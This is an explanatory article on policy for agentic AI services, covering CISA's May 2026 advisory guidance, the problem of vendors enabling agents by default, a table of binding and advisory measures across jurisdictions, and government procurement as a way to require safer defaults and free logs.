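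CISA and allied agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May 2026, the same day that Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale. The guidance is for developers and vendors as well as organisations that use agents, according to MeriTalk's *CISA offers guide for careful agentic AI adoption*. A passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until security practices and standards mature, to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains.

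That advice is hard to follow when an agent is on by default, because the firm never decided to adopt the agent. A vendor that followed the same principle would leave powerful agents off until an administrator had set limits, and would make their actions easy to undo. But vendors don't have to do this, because the agencies' advice isn't binding.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Bearing on agents at work |
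|---|---|---|
| EU commitments on Teams | Binding on Microsoft | None directly, but a model for unbundling |
| Australian case on Copilot | Allegations under a binding consumer law | None directly, because it covers home plans |
| British consumer investigation | No finding yet | None directly, for the same reason |
| British market-status investigation | Proposed decision; any later conduct rules would bind | Could cover bundling and defaults |
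| Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations | Advice | Support free logs |
| CISA's guidance on agents | Advice | Covers agents directly |

The documents that deal most directly with security are therefore advisory, while the binding measures concern competition or honest selling. Governments can partly make up for this through what they require as customers. The Board recommended that the United States update the programme through which it approves cloud services for federal agencies. If a government required free logs or an agent that is off by default as a condition of approval, a vendor that wanted its business would have to comply. Private firms wouldn't automatically get the same default, since vendors often sell governments a separate version. But Microsoft extended its free logs to customers worldwide, including those with no security staff to ask for them.
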